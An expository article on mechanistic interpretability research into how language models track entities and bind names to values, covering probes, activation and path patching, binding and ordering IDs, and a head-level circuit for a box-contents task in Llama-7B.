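# Positional pointer signals in attention queries for entity tracking and variable binding

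## Attention heads, queries and the tests used to trace them

Entity tracking is the ability to follow the things a text mentions and what is true of each at a given moment. It depends on a simpler operation, variable binding, which links each name to its value so that a later mention of the name brings back the right value. Large language models do both with some success. For example, after a list of which object is in which box, a capable model completes "Box F contains the" with the object in Box F.

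In the models researchers have studied, entity tracking relies partly on a positional pointer signal. Some attention heads (components that move information between words) compute whether the wanted item came first, second or third in the list, and write that position into the model's internal state at the last word. Later heads use the position to find the item and copy it. The evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, and it rests on a handful of experimental methods that can each give misleading results.

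### The residual stream and the attention head

The models studied are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last token into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

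Each layer consists of an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately, and several attention heads that work in parallel. Only the heads move information from one token to another. For "apple" near the start of a text to affect the prediction at the end, some head has to carry information about it forward.

A head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices. From the vector $x_i$ at the token where it will write, it computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. From the vector $x_j$ at each token up to and including that one, it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1:

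$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Real models divide the attention scores by a constant before converting them to weights. A head "attends to" a token when its weight on that token is large. Queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes and how it writes it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, and most of what follows depends on this.

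### How one head affects another

Heads in different layers interact only through the residual stream. An earlier head's output can change a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition alter where the later head attends, while V-composition alters what it moves from the positions it attends to.

The routes also differ in where the earlier head must write its signal. A query comes from the token at which the later head is active, so a signal that acts through the query must already be at that token. Keys and values come from the tokens the head attends to, so a signal that acts through them must be further back in the text. The best-known example of K-composition is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. An earlier head stores information at each token about the previous token, and the induction head's keys use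 that information. When "A" appears a second time, the induction head therefore attends to the token that followed the first "A".

Changing a head's query can change which token it copies from. Suppose a head has two-dimensional queries and keys, its scores need no scaling, and the text contains two tokens, "apple" with key (1,0) and "clock" with key (0,1). With the query (0,4), the scores are 0 for "apple" and 4 for "clock". Their exponentials are 1 and about 54.6, so the weights are about 0.02 and 0.98, and the head copies almost entirely from "clock". With the query (4,0), the weights are reversed.

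If the first coordinate of a key marks the first item in a list, then the query (4,0) selects the first item, whatever that item is. It would select "book" just as well from a list that began with a book. An earlier head that writes a vector which $W_Q$ maps to (4,0) therefore redirects the later head without passing on the answer itself. The size of the query also matters. The query (0,1) points the same way as (0,4) but favours "clock" by only 0.73 to 0.27, so the output is a blend of the two items. Exchanging the two keys while keeping the query at (0,4) also moves attention to "apple", so the output alone cannot show whether the keys or the query changed.

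### The box task

Most experiments on this signal use a version of the task that Kim and Schuster (2023) designed in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* to test whether models follow changes of state. Each scenario has seven boxes with up to three objects in each, followed by twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete "Box N contains" for every box, at the start and after each operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. Kim and Schuster chose boxes because a model can't use world knowledge to guess what is in them, as it might if it had learned that eggs end up in bowls.

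A seven-box prompt without operations looks like this:

> The apple is in Box F, the clock is in Box Q, the rope is in Box X, the cup is in Box B, the map is in Box M, the bell is in Box T, the brush is in Box D. Box F contains the

The answer is "apple". *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that when no operation touches the box in question, copying from the initial description is enough. This version therefore tests binding but not state change. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find the heads in Llama-7B that are involved in the task. They labelled the boxes with random letters and put the object before the label in the list but after it in the question. If the order had been the same in both, a model could have answered by finding the longest matching stretch of text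 and continuing from there. A guess among the seven objects is right about 14% of the time.

The box task is one instance of a general form, in which a text states that entity $e_1$ has attribute $a_1$, $e_2$ has $a_2$ and so on, then names one entity $e_q$ again, and the model must supply $a_q$. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) uses two people and the cities they live in. On that version, the small model Pythia 1B put the correct city first 49% of the time but scored it above the wrong city 73% of the time, because its top choice was often some other word. Results in this literature can change quite a bit with the choice of measure.

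In an ordinary prompt, a model could find the right answer, such as "apple", by the word itself, by the label beside it, or by its position in the list. The output would be the same in each case, so accuracy alone cannot show which cue the model relied on.

### Why decoding is not enough

Researchers can look for the order directly with a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some fact from a model's activations (the numbers it computes during a run). If a linear probe can recover "third in the list" from the residual stream at the last token, then the residual stream contains that information in a linearly readable form.

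A probe can decode information that no part of the model uses. Elhage and colleagues note that information written to the residual stream persists until a later layer removes it, and that each head reads only a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands. Suppose the residual stream in the toy example had a third coordinate that recorded the order perfectly but that $W_Q$ multiplied by zero. A probe would score 100% on that coordinate, but changing it would not affect the head's attention.

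Probes can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the ability they are meant to detect. Kim and Schuster reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a probe recovered the state of 75–76% of the beakers in a task about pouring liquids. In 87.6% of the cases, the beaker had not changed or ended up empty, and both outcomes are easy to guess. The probe was right in 86.8% of those cases and 3.1% of the rest. Controls help with this problem. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes to detect whether the text had mentioned an object at all, as a baseline for their main probes. Even with controls, though, a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers.

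Attention weights can mislead in a similar way. A screen for the names-and-cities task picked out five heads in Pythia 1B, but these heads gave similar attention to the right city (0.30–0.40) and the wrong one (0.20–0.34). According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, their main function is to direct attention to the start-of-text marker. Finding out what a model uses requires changing something inside it and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

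### Activation patching and interchange interventions

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one. The model computes everything downstream as usual, and the researcher compares the output with that of an unpatched run. Heimersheim and Nanda treat "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses "interchange intervention" for the case relevant here, where the replacement comes from another real input rather than zeros or an average.

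Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the result. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A alone recovers the result, while corrupting A alone does nothing. Running only one of the tests can therefore miss components that matter.

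The method is more powerful when the two prompts are chosen so that rival explanations predict different outputs. Prakash and colleagues give an example with three boxes. In the original prompt, Boxes X, Y and Z hold a document, a pot and a cross, and the question is about Box X, so the right answer is "document". In the alternate prompt, Boxes A, B and C hold a book, a cup and a computer, and the question is about Box C, so the right answer is "computer". The experimenter then copies an activation at the last token of the alternate run into the original run. If the activation carries the answer, the output becomes "computer". If it carries nothing relevant, the output stays "document". If it carries the position, "third", the output becomes "cross", which is not the right answer to either prompt and does not appear in the alternate one. That result would be hard to explain unless later components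 took a position from the copied activation and applied it to the original list.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which this happens. For $N$ pairs, with $t_n$ the output that the hypothesis predicts for pair $n$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{patched output}_n = t_n\right]$$

Researchers usually compute the score layer by layer, as Tang and colleagues do. A low score at some layer can mean either that the order has not reached that token yet or that the model has already used it. In the second case, the transplant also carries over the fetched word, so the output is "computer" instead.

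A high score shows that, on these prompts, the activation carries the order in a form the rest of the model uses. It does not show whether the transplanted order enters a later head's query directly or passes through several intermediate steps first. The score also cannot separate things that vary together. If both lists had used the labels X, Y and Z in the same sequence, "third" and "Box Z" would have predicted the same word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a transplanted value may be incompatible with its new surroundings and push the model into states that no real text produces.

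### Path patching along a single edge

Path patching isolates the route by which a head affects later computation. An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of the head, whereas a path patch lets the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the query, key or value input of a particular later head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed their version in *Interpretability in the Wild* while tracing indirect object identification, the task of predicting which of two people receives something.

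The procedure takes four runs. The first two record the model's activations on the original prompt and on an altered one. In the third, the researcher runs the original prompt but gives the sending head its output from the altered prompt, freezes every other head at its original output, and records the query the receiving head would then compute. In the fourth, the researcher runs the original prompt again, replaces the receiving head's query with the recorded one, and recomputes everything after it. If the model's output changes, the sending head affects it through the receiving head's query. Replacing the receiving head's key or value instead of its query tests the other two kinds of composition.

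Prakash and colleagues score a path by the relative change in the probability of the correct word, $(p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}})/p_{\text{org}}$. If patching a path lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.15, the score is −0.75. They start from the heads that directly affect the output and work backwards, adding the paths with the most negative scores.

A path patch does not reveal the content of the signal. Prakash and colleagues randomised the objects, labels and question together in their altered prompts, so a strongly negative score means that something relevant travels along that edge, but it could be the order, the label or the word. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs, so they count a path that runs through an MLP as "direct". A large effect through the query also leaves open what the keys contribute. Only an intervention on the keys can show what the query matches.

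### Mean ablation and faithfulness

The heads found by such a search form a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is supposed to account for the behaviour. The standard test is to disable all other components and check whether the circuit still produces the behaviour.

Setting a head's output to zero is a crude way to disable it, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and instead used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the set, so what it removes depends on the prompts chosen. For example, if the answer always comes third in those prompts, the head's average output would still encode that position.

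Faithfulness compares the circuit with the whole model. Prakash and colleagues define it as the ratio $F(\text{Cir})/F(M)$, where $F$ is accuracy on 500 prompts with all attention heads outside the circuit set to their mean. Wang and colleagues use the difference in performance instead. A ratio of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model, but the ratio can also exceed 1. Prakash and colleagues report a circuit with an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model, and they suspect that the ablation had removed heads that lower accuracy. By the same reasoning, a ratio of exactly 1 could result from removing both helpful and harmful heads whose effects cancel out.

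Redundancy can also hide part of a mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits and either one suffices, finding one gives perfect faithfulness but misses half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also test completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking that performance falls equally in both. Some heads in real models have little effect until an ablation disables neighbouring heads, and then restore much of the lost effect (about 70% in one result that Heimersheim and Nanda cite). A single ablation can therefore make an important head look dispensable.

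Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give two more reasons for caution. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, so a search seems to return one of many adequate subgraphs. They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections the search had selected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The faithfulness scores for the box task use the more generous method, since Prakash and colleagues keep or ablate whole heads. Those scores support the list of heads but provide rather little evidence about the edges between them, such as whether one head acts through another head's query.

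### Learned masks

Patching one head at a time misses heads that matter only as a group, and trying every group would take far too long. Desiderata-based component masking, which Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, introduced, finds the group by optimisation. A desideratum is a set of triples: an original prompt, an alternate prompt, and the target output that should result if the right components receive their alternate activations. Every component $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

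$$w_i\, v_i + (1 - w_i)\, v_i^{\text{alt}}$$

so that $w_i = 1$ leaves the component alone and $w_i = 0$ replaces it completely. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to produce the targets, a penalty keeps the number of replaced components small, and at the end the weights round to 0 or 1.

Davies and colleagues applied this method to LLaMA-13B, using arithmetic prompts that give a variable a value and then use it. They wanted to find the components that copy the value to the last token before any calculation. The first desideratum was that transplanting those components from a prompt with a different value should change the answer accordingly. The second was that transplanting them from a prompt with a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, should not change the answer. Out of 1,640 components, the method selected nine attention heads and one MLP, which met the first desideratum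 on 84% of held-out prompts and the second on 82%.

When Davies and colleagues dropped the requirement about operations, the mask scored even higher on the remaining one (93%) but selected different components, a cluster of late MLPs that they think write the finished answer. Those components also changed the output when only the operation differed, and the model kept its original answer on just 11% of such prompts. Someone who looked only at the 93% score would have identified the wrong mechanism. A mask can distinguish between components' roles only if the desiderata test for the difference, so Prakash and colleagues wrote three for the box task, one each for the object, the label and the position. The three-box example above is the one for position.

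A mask can also be learned over directions in the residual stream instead of whole heads. Tang and colleagues do this using the axes from a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Such a mask can show whether two operations use the same subspace. It has more freedom to fit its targets than a mask over heads, so accuracy on held-out prompts matters more. Both kinds of mask identify activations that carry the order and influence the output, but they don't show which edges carry that influence. To claim that an order reaches a later head through its query, a researcher needs a mask or an interchange intervention to identify the signal's content and a path patch to identify its route, ideally on the same heads and prompts.

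## The identifiers that tie an entity to its attribute

Suppose a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model reading it has to keep Alice with France and Bob with Thailand. These pairs hold only in this text, so the model cannot have learned them in training and must record them in its activations as it reads. It could write "Alice" directly into the vector at "France". It could also put the same internal label at both tokens, marking that they belong together without containing any information about Alice or France. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found evidence for the shared label and called it a binding ID.

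### Binding IDs

Let $Z_{E_k}$ be the residual stream, at every layer, at the token for the $k$-th entity in the text, and let $Z_{A_k}$ be the same for its attribute, counting from 0. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that each can be treated as a function of two things:

$$Z_{E_k} \approx \Gamma_E(e, k), \qquad Z_{A_k} \approx \Gamma_A(a, k)$$

Here $e$ and $a$ are the content (Alice, France) and $k$ is the binding ID. When a question names an entity, the model retrieves the attribute whose activation contains the same $k$. Under the hypothesis, the activations may also hold other information, but none of it affects the answer.

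Two predictions follow, and Feng and Steinhardt tested both on LLaMA-30B with texts like the one above, followed by a question such as "Which city does Bob live in?" The first, factorizability, is that swapping the content should preserve the binding. They replaced the activations at "France" with those of the first country in another text, say "Italy". Since Italy also came first, its activations should carry the same label, and the model should now answer that Alice lives in Rome. It did, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. Replacing the name worked too. When they replaced both the name and the country, the new name retrieved the new capital, while a question about Alice produced roughly equal probabilities for all the options. They froze the activations at the other tokens in the passage, so the swap could not have worked by altering those.

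Factorizability doesn't establish that the label is abstract. A model that found the answer by its place in the text would also pass this test, because the new country is in the same place as the old one. The second prediction, position independence, addresses this possibility by requiring that the binding stay intact when the activations are moved.

The LLaMA and Pythia models make the test possible because they use rotary position embeddings. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the attention score between tokens $m$ and $n$ is

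$$q_m^\top k_n = (R_m W_Q x_m)^\top (R_n W_K x_n)$$

The embedding does not write the position into the residual stream $x_n$, so an experimenter can make a token appear to be elsewhere by changing $R_n$ to the rotation for another position, without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other in small steps until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries. If the model matched names to countries by position, its answers should have switched. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries had a gradual effect: a country became slightly more probable the later it appeared, whichever person the question was about. They regard this as a bias towards recent tokens and correct for it by subtracting each option's median log probability before scoring accuracy.

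### Changing the label alone

Swapping whole activations moves the content and the label together. To change only the label, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the model adds the two:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k), \qquad \Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)$$

If so, subtracting the average activation of first attributes from that of second attributes leaves only the difference between their labels, because the content averages out. They estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country and subtracted it from the second. Each country should then keep its content but have the other's label. The table gives the accuracy of the model's answers, scored against the original text.

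| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city, since a damaged model would choose at random and be right about half the time. The row in which both exchanges cancel out is the most informative because it shows that the answer depends on whether the two labels match and hardly at all on which labels they are.

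The model also uses the altered labels in further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, LLaMA-65B had to infer where a person lives and then look up which colour the resident of that city likes. Exchanging one set of labels reduced accuracy from 0.73–0.79 to 0.24–0.28, and exchanging both restored it to 0.71–0.77.

The labels are not a fixed set of separate symbols. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in a two-pair text with new ones, made by mixing the difference vectors in various proportions. The model answered at chance when the two new labels were close together but answered well when they were far apart, even for mixtures outside the range of the original labels. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare the labels through attention scores.

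The same interventions worked on most of the tasks tested and in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, and their effects were stronger in larger models. Labels also transferred between tasks. In a three-pair version of the capitals task, where chance is 0.33, labels estimated from the task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88. Labels from a task that lists all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, labels from one about favourite foods gave 0.80, and labels from one about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Random vectors gave 0.31.

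Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception to the binding ID hypothesis in Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned model. They gave it a multiple-choice task in which the options came before the question, for example "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive". They copied activations from a text with the letters exchanged, but only at the end of each option word ("ative") and the space after it. These tokens are identical in the two texts and the options come in the same order, so the hypothesis predicts that copying them should have no effect, but it changed the answer almost completely. In this task the model seems to store the letter at the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

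### Ordering IDs

In all of these experiments, $k$ is the order of mention. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over first attributes and over second attributes, and their templates always list the attributes in the same order as the entities. The label could therefore encode the order of mention, or it could be an arbitrary mark that the model assigns in that order.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for a representation of the ordering ID, which they define as an item's place among items of its kind, whether or not the text relates the item to anything. They ran 1,000 seven-box prompts through Llama2-7B, collected the residual stream at the box letter in the question (the "Z" in "Box Z contains the"), and applied principal component analysis. In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8, the first component arranged the activations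 by the box's position in the list, regardless of its letter. Although the analysis was not given the order, this component predicted it about as well as a direction fitted for that purpose.

This much is decoding. To test whether the model uses the direction, Dai and colleagues edited the activation of the first box in the question:

$$x^{*} = x + \alpha B\,(B^\top x + \beta v)$$

The columns of $B$ are the principal directions, $v$ is the size of a step, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. In one prompt the boxes held, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question was about the box with the coffee. One step changed the answer to "stone" and two steps to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", and four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues explain the repeats and skips by noting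 that each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed-size step can fall short or overshoot. On average, taking $\beta$ steps gave the largest boost to the item roughly $\beta$ places later. The pattern was similar with five other relations (such as objects sold by people) and in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

We would not expect arbitrary labels to lie in order along a line, so the result is good evidence that the identifier encodes order, at least at the token Dai and colleagues edited. That token is the second mention of the box, shortly before the token where the model has to answer. They did not examine the activations in the list or identify the heads involved, so their experiment does not show that the address encodes the same order as the pointer, which a lookback would require.

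Order is also distinct from binding. Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that nothing was in any box (for example, "the bell and Box F are scattered around"). The order coordinates of the objects and boxes remained strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original prompts. The model apparently numbers the items it reads even when the text does not connect them. It could therefore build a binding ID from an ordering ID. Dai and colleagues interpret the result this way, but they did not observe that step directly.

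### Four meanings of "position"

"Position" can refer to at least four things in this literature. The absolute token index counts tokens from the start of the text. Relative distance counts the tokens between two places, such as an item and the question about it, and rotary embeddings make this distance available to attention. List order counts items, regardless of how many tokens each one takes up. The fourth is an arbitrary label that correlates with order, as if the model marked the first pair "red" and the second "blue". In an ordinary list the four vary together, since an item later in the order has a higher index, a shorter distance to the question and a different label.

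The experiments separate them in several ways.

| Manipulation | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler words before the list | Token index | Distance to the question, order | Order coordinate almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler |
| A run of "ah, ah, ..." after the first pair | Distance from the first pair to everything after it | Order | One step from the first box still selects the second item |
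| Moving finished activations with the rotary embedding | Apparent index and distance | Stored label | Answers almost unchanged |
| Exchanging labels with mean differences | Stored label | Index, distance and order of the words | Answers switch |

Filler before the list shifts the question as much as the items, so the distances between them stay the same and the result rules out only the absolute index. Interjections between the items test relative distance. If a step along the direction meant a fixed number of tokens, then with a long run of "ah" after the first pair, a step from the first box would land on an interjection, and the model should no longer choose the second item. Dai and colleagues used the same step size as before and got similar results. In another control, they repeated a statement about a box already mentioned, which adds tokens without adding a new box. They could then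 compare a second box and a third box with the same token index, and the direction still separated them by order.

An ordering ID is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position makes almost no difference, because the two concern different moments. A model can work out an item's order while it reads the list and store the result in the residual stream at that item. The rotary intervention comes afterwards and changes where the item appears to be, but leaves the stored result unchanged. The test therefore rules out a lookup by token index or distance at the time of the question, but doesn't show how the model chose the label in the first place. The mean-difference experiment also fits this account, since the answers follow the exchanged labels even though the words stay in their original order.

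The distinction between an order and an arbitrary label is the least secure of the four. The evidence for it, the sequence of identifiers along a single direction, comes from fairly short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that in longer lists, order becomes unreliable for items in the middle, and models supplement it with other cues such as the name.

### One token, two entities

In the binding ID account, each token holds one entity or attribute and one label. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested whether a token late in a list can hold information about several entities. They wrote 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters in four sentences each. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. They recorded the residual stream of Qwen3-32B at the full stops, in layer 45 of 64, and trained a probe to predict the trait of every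 character the text had described so far.

An ordinary linear probe assumes that the model represents "patient" the same way wherever it occurs. Bogdan and Lindsey's probe instead has $K$ linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight to give each slot:

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $W_k$ is the $k$-th classifier and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is the router's weight on that classifier for character $e$. Training adjusts the classifiers and routers together, so nobody assigns the slots their roles. With one slot, average accuracy was 29.7%, compared with about 7% for a random guess. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four. In Llama-3.3-70B, it rose similarly, from 29.7% with one slot to 46.6% with two.

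The probe's accuracy depended on the character's position in the text. It was nearly perfect for the character that the current sentence describes, good for the one immediately before, and much worse for earlier characters, except the first in the text. One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. Their weights were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.11$), so "this character is patient" and "the last character was patient" lie along quite different directions.

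Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses both slots, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." In one experiment, the model had to say whether anyone in a list was tall, when nobody was. Patching in the activations at Alice's sentence from a list where she was tall pushed the model towards "yes". Doing the same at Bob's sentence, where the activations hold Alice's trait in the prior-entity slot, had virtually no effect. In another experiment, the model had to complete "The tall character is named". Patching the sentences about the characters whose traits had switched changed the name it gave, but patching the sentences after them did not. Each experiment used 200 trials.

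In the first experiment, the unpatched list gave the model no reason to say "yes", so patching the second copy of the trait should have had some effect if the model could have used either copy. The result doesn't rule out that the model uses the copies in some way that requires both at once.

The model uses the prior-entity slot to relate neighbouring characters, but not to retrieve a fact about one person. Patching the slot changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" Steering it, by adding the direction for a conflicting trait to the input of the MLP layers, made the model more likely to report that neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

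Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that push a model to store two bindings at one token: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to say, for example, what Alice prepares. With two possible answers, chance is 50%, and a model that stored only one binding per object and guessed the other would score 75%. Over 400 prompts, Qwen3-32B was barely above chance, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, often made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name can hold its own binding.

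Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models at the time, succeeded most consistently on the original sentences. They might store two bindings at one token or spread them over neighbouring tokens, such as "food" and the full stop after it. Their weights are not public and these possibilities cannot be distinguished by accuracy alone, so it is unclear whether they have a new binding mechanism or a way around the limits of the old one.

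### The objection to subspace patching

Several of these results come from changing an activation along chosen directions instead of replacing all of it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output as $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. The third carries the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the diagonal between the first two values, the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $4 + 1 = 5$. The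 network therefore seems to store its input along that diagonal, even though the third value, which normally determines the output, never changed.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They looked for a direction encoding the order of the two names using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. In the hidden layer of one MLP, patching the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole hidden layer slightly increased the preference. In the residual stream, the three corresponding patches reduced the preference by 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6% (anything over 100% means that the preference reversed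 on average). They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers compute at a token must pass through it, and checking the result by other means.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third value in the toy network, which determines the output, fails the same check, because patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5 once its ineffective part is removed. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Their first point is a good reason not to rely on that check alone, but it does not explain why the trained direction had an effect in the MLP when patching the whole hidden layer did not.

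The residual stream is a weaker safeguard than Makelov and colleagues hoped. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. In their simplest example, patching the whole activation moves the output by 1, patching the best single direction moves it by 1.207, and patching the remainder moves it by −0.207. Training a direction for the largest effect selects such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a trained direction in the last residual-stream state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. At earlier layers, trained directions had effects even at some places where replacing the whole state had no significant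 effect. The excess of 140.7% over 123.6% in GPT-2 may have the same cause, since Makelov and colleagues also trained that direction to shift the output.

The objection does not apply to Feng and Steinhardt's factorizability and position tests, which involve no chosen subspace. It is also weak against their mean differences, because they did not select those vectors for their effect on the output. A dormant direction, by definition, has about the same value in both groups of texts, so it adds almost nothing to the difference between their averages. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under fairly simple conditions and to a first approximation, patching along a mean difference has no larger effect than patching the whole state, although they warn that their results cover patching and not adding vectors. The objection is stronger against the experiment with mixed labels, since some of the mixtures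 may fall outside what real texts produce.

Dormant pathways don't undermine Bogdan and Lindsey's retrieval experiments either. The experiments patched complete activations, and a dormant pathway could explain an unexpected effect but not the absence of one.

The ordering ID results are more vulnerable. Principal component analysis doesn't use the output, so it avoids the selection effect. But Dai and colleagues chose the layer where the edits worked best, and in Llama2-7B they scaled the edits by a factor of 3, which could push an activation beyond its normal range. They also tried a gentler edit, adding the average difference between first and later boxes within the subspace, scaled by 1.25, and the answers shifted in much the same way. A more direct check would replace the whole activation at the same token and layer with one from a question about another box and compare the effects.

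That comparison matters most when training selects directions for their effect on the output, as with the masks that Tang and colleagues learn over principal component axes. The masks' accuracy on held-out prompts shows that they generalise, but a dormant pathway can generalise too. For example, Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction kept its effect on sentences with new names and templates.

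## The circuit that finds the contents of a box in Llama-7B

Dai and colleagues showed that Llama2-7B represents a box's place in the list at the token where the question names the box. They did not identify the heads that write or use this place. Prakash and colleagues traced such heads in Llama-7B, an earlier model of the same size. Their circuit has four groups of heads that together bring the place of the box in question to the last token and use it there to find the object.

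### The four groups on one prompt

Consider this prompt:

> The apple is in Box F, the clock is in Box Q, the rope is in Box X, the cup is in Box B, the map is in Box M, the bell is in Box T, the brush is in Box D. Box B contains the

The right answer, "cup", is the fourth object. The information the model uses to find it passes through the "B" in the list, the "B" in the question and the final "the".

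Five heads called Structure Readers are active at the "B" in the list. They attend mostly to the words of that item, "the cup is in Box B", and write the information from those words into the residual stream at "B".

Twenty Position Detectors are active at the "B" in the question. They attend back to the "B" in the list and copy information from it, including what the Structure Readers wrote there. Their output contains the position, "fourth". This link is V-composition, because the Structure Readers affect the Position Detectors' values.

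Seven Position Transmitters are active at the final "the". They attend to the "B" in the question and copy the order from there to the last token, so this link is V-composition too.

The 40 Value Fetchers are also active at the final "the". They form their queries from the residual stream, where the Position Transmitters have written the order, so the Position Transmitters change where the Value Fetchers attend. This is the circuit's only Q-composition link. The Value Fetchers attend to "cup" and copy it to the output.

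| Group | Heads | Layers | Active at | Attends to | Link to the next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers (D) | 5 | 8–12 | "B" in the list | Words of the same item | Value |
| Position Detectors (C) | 20 | 1–13 | "B" in the question | "B" in the list | Value |
| Position Transmitters (B) | 7 | 11–19 | Final "the" | "B" in the question | Query |
| Value Fetchers (A) | 40 | 14–29 | Final "the" | "cup" | Output |

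In this account, the word "cup" goes from the place where it occurs to the last token in a single step, without passing through either "B". The other three groups only help direct the Value Fetchers' attention.

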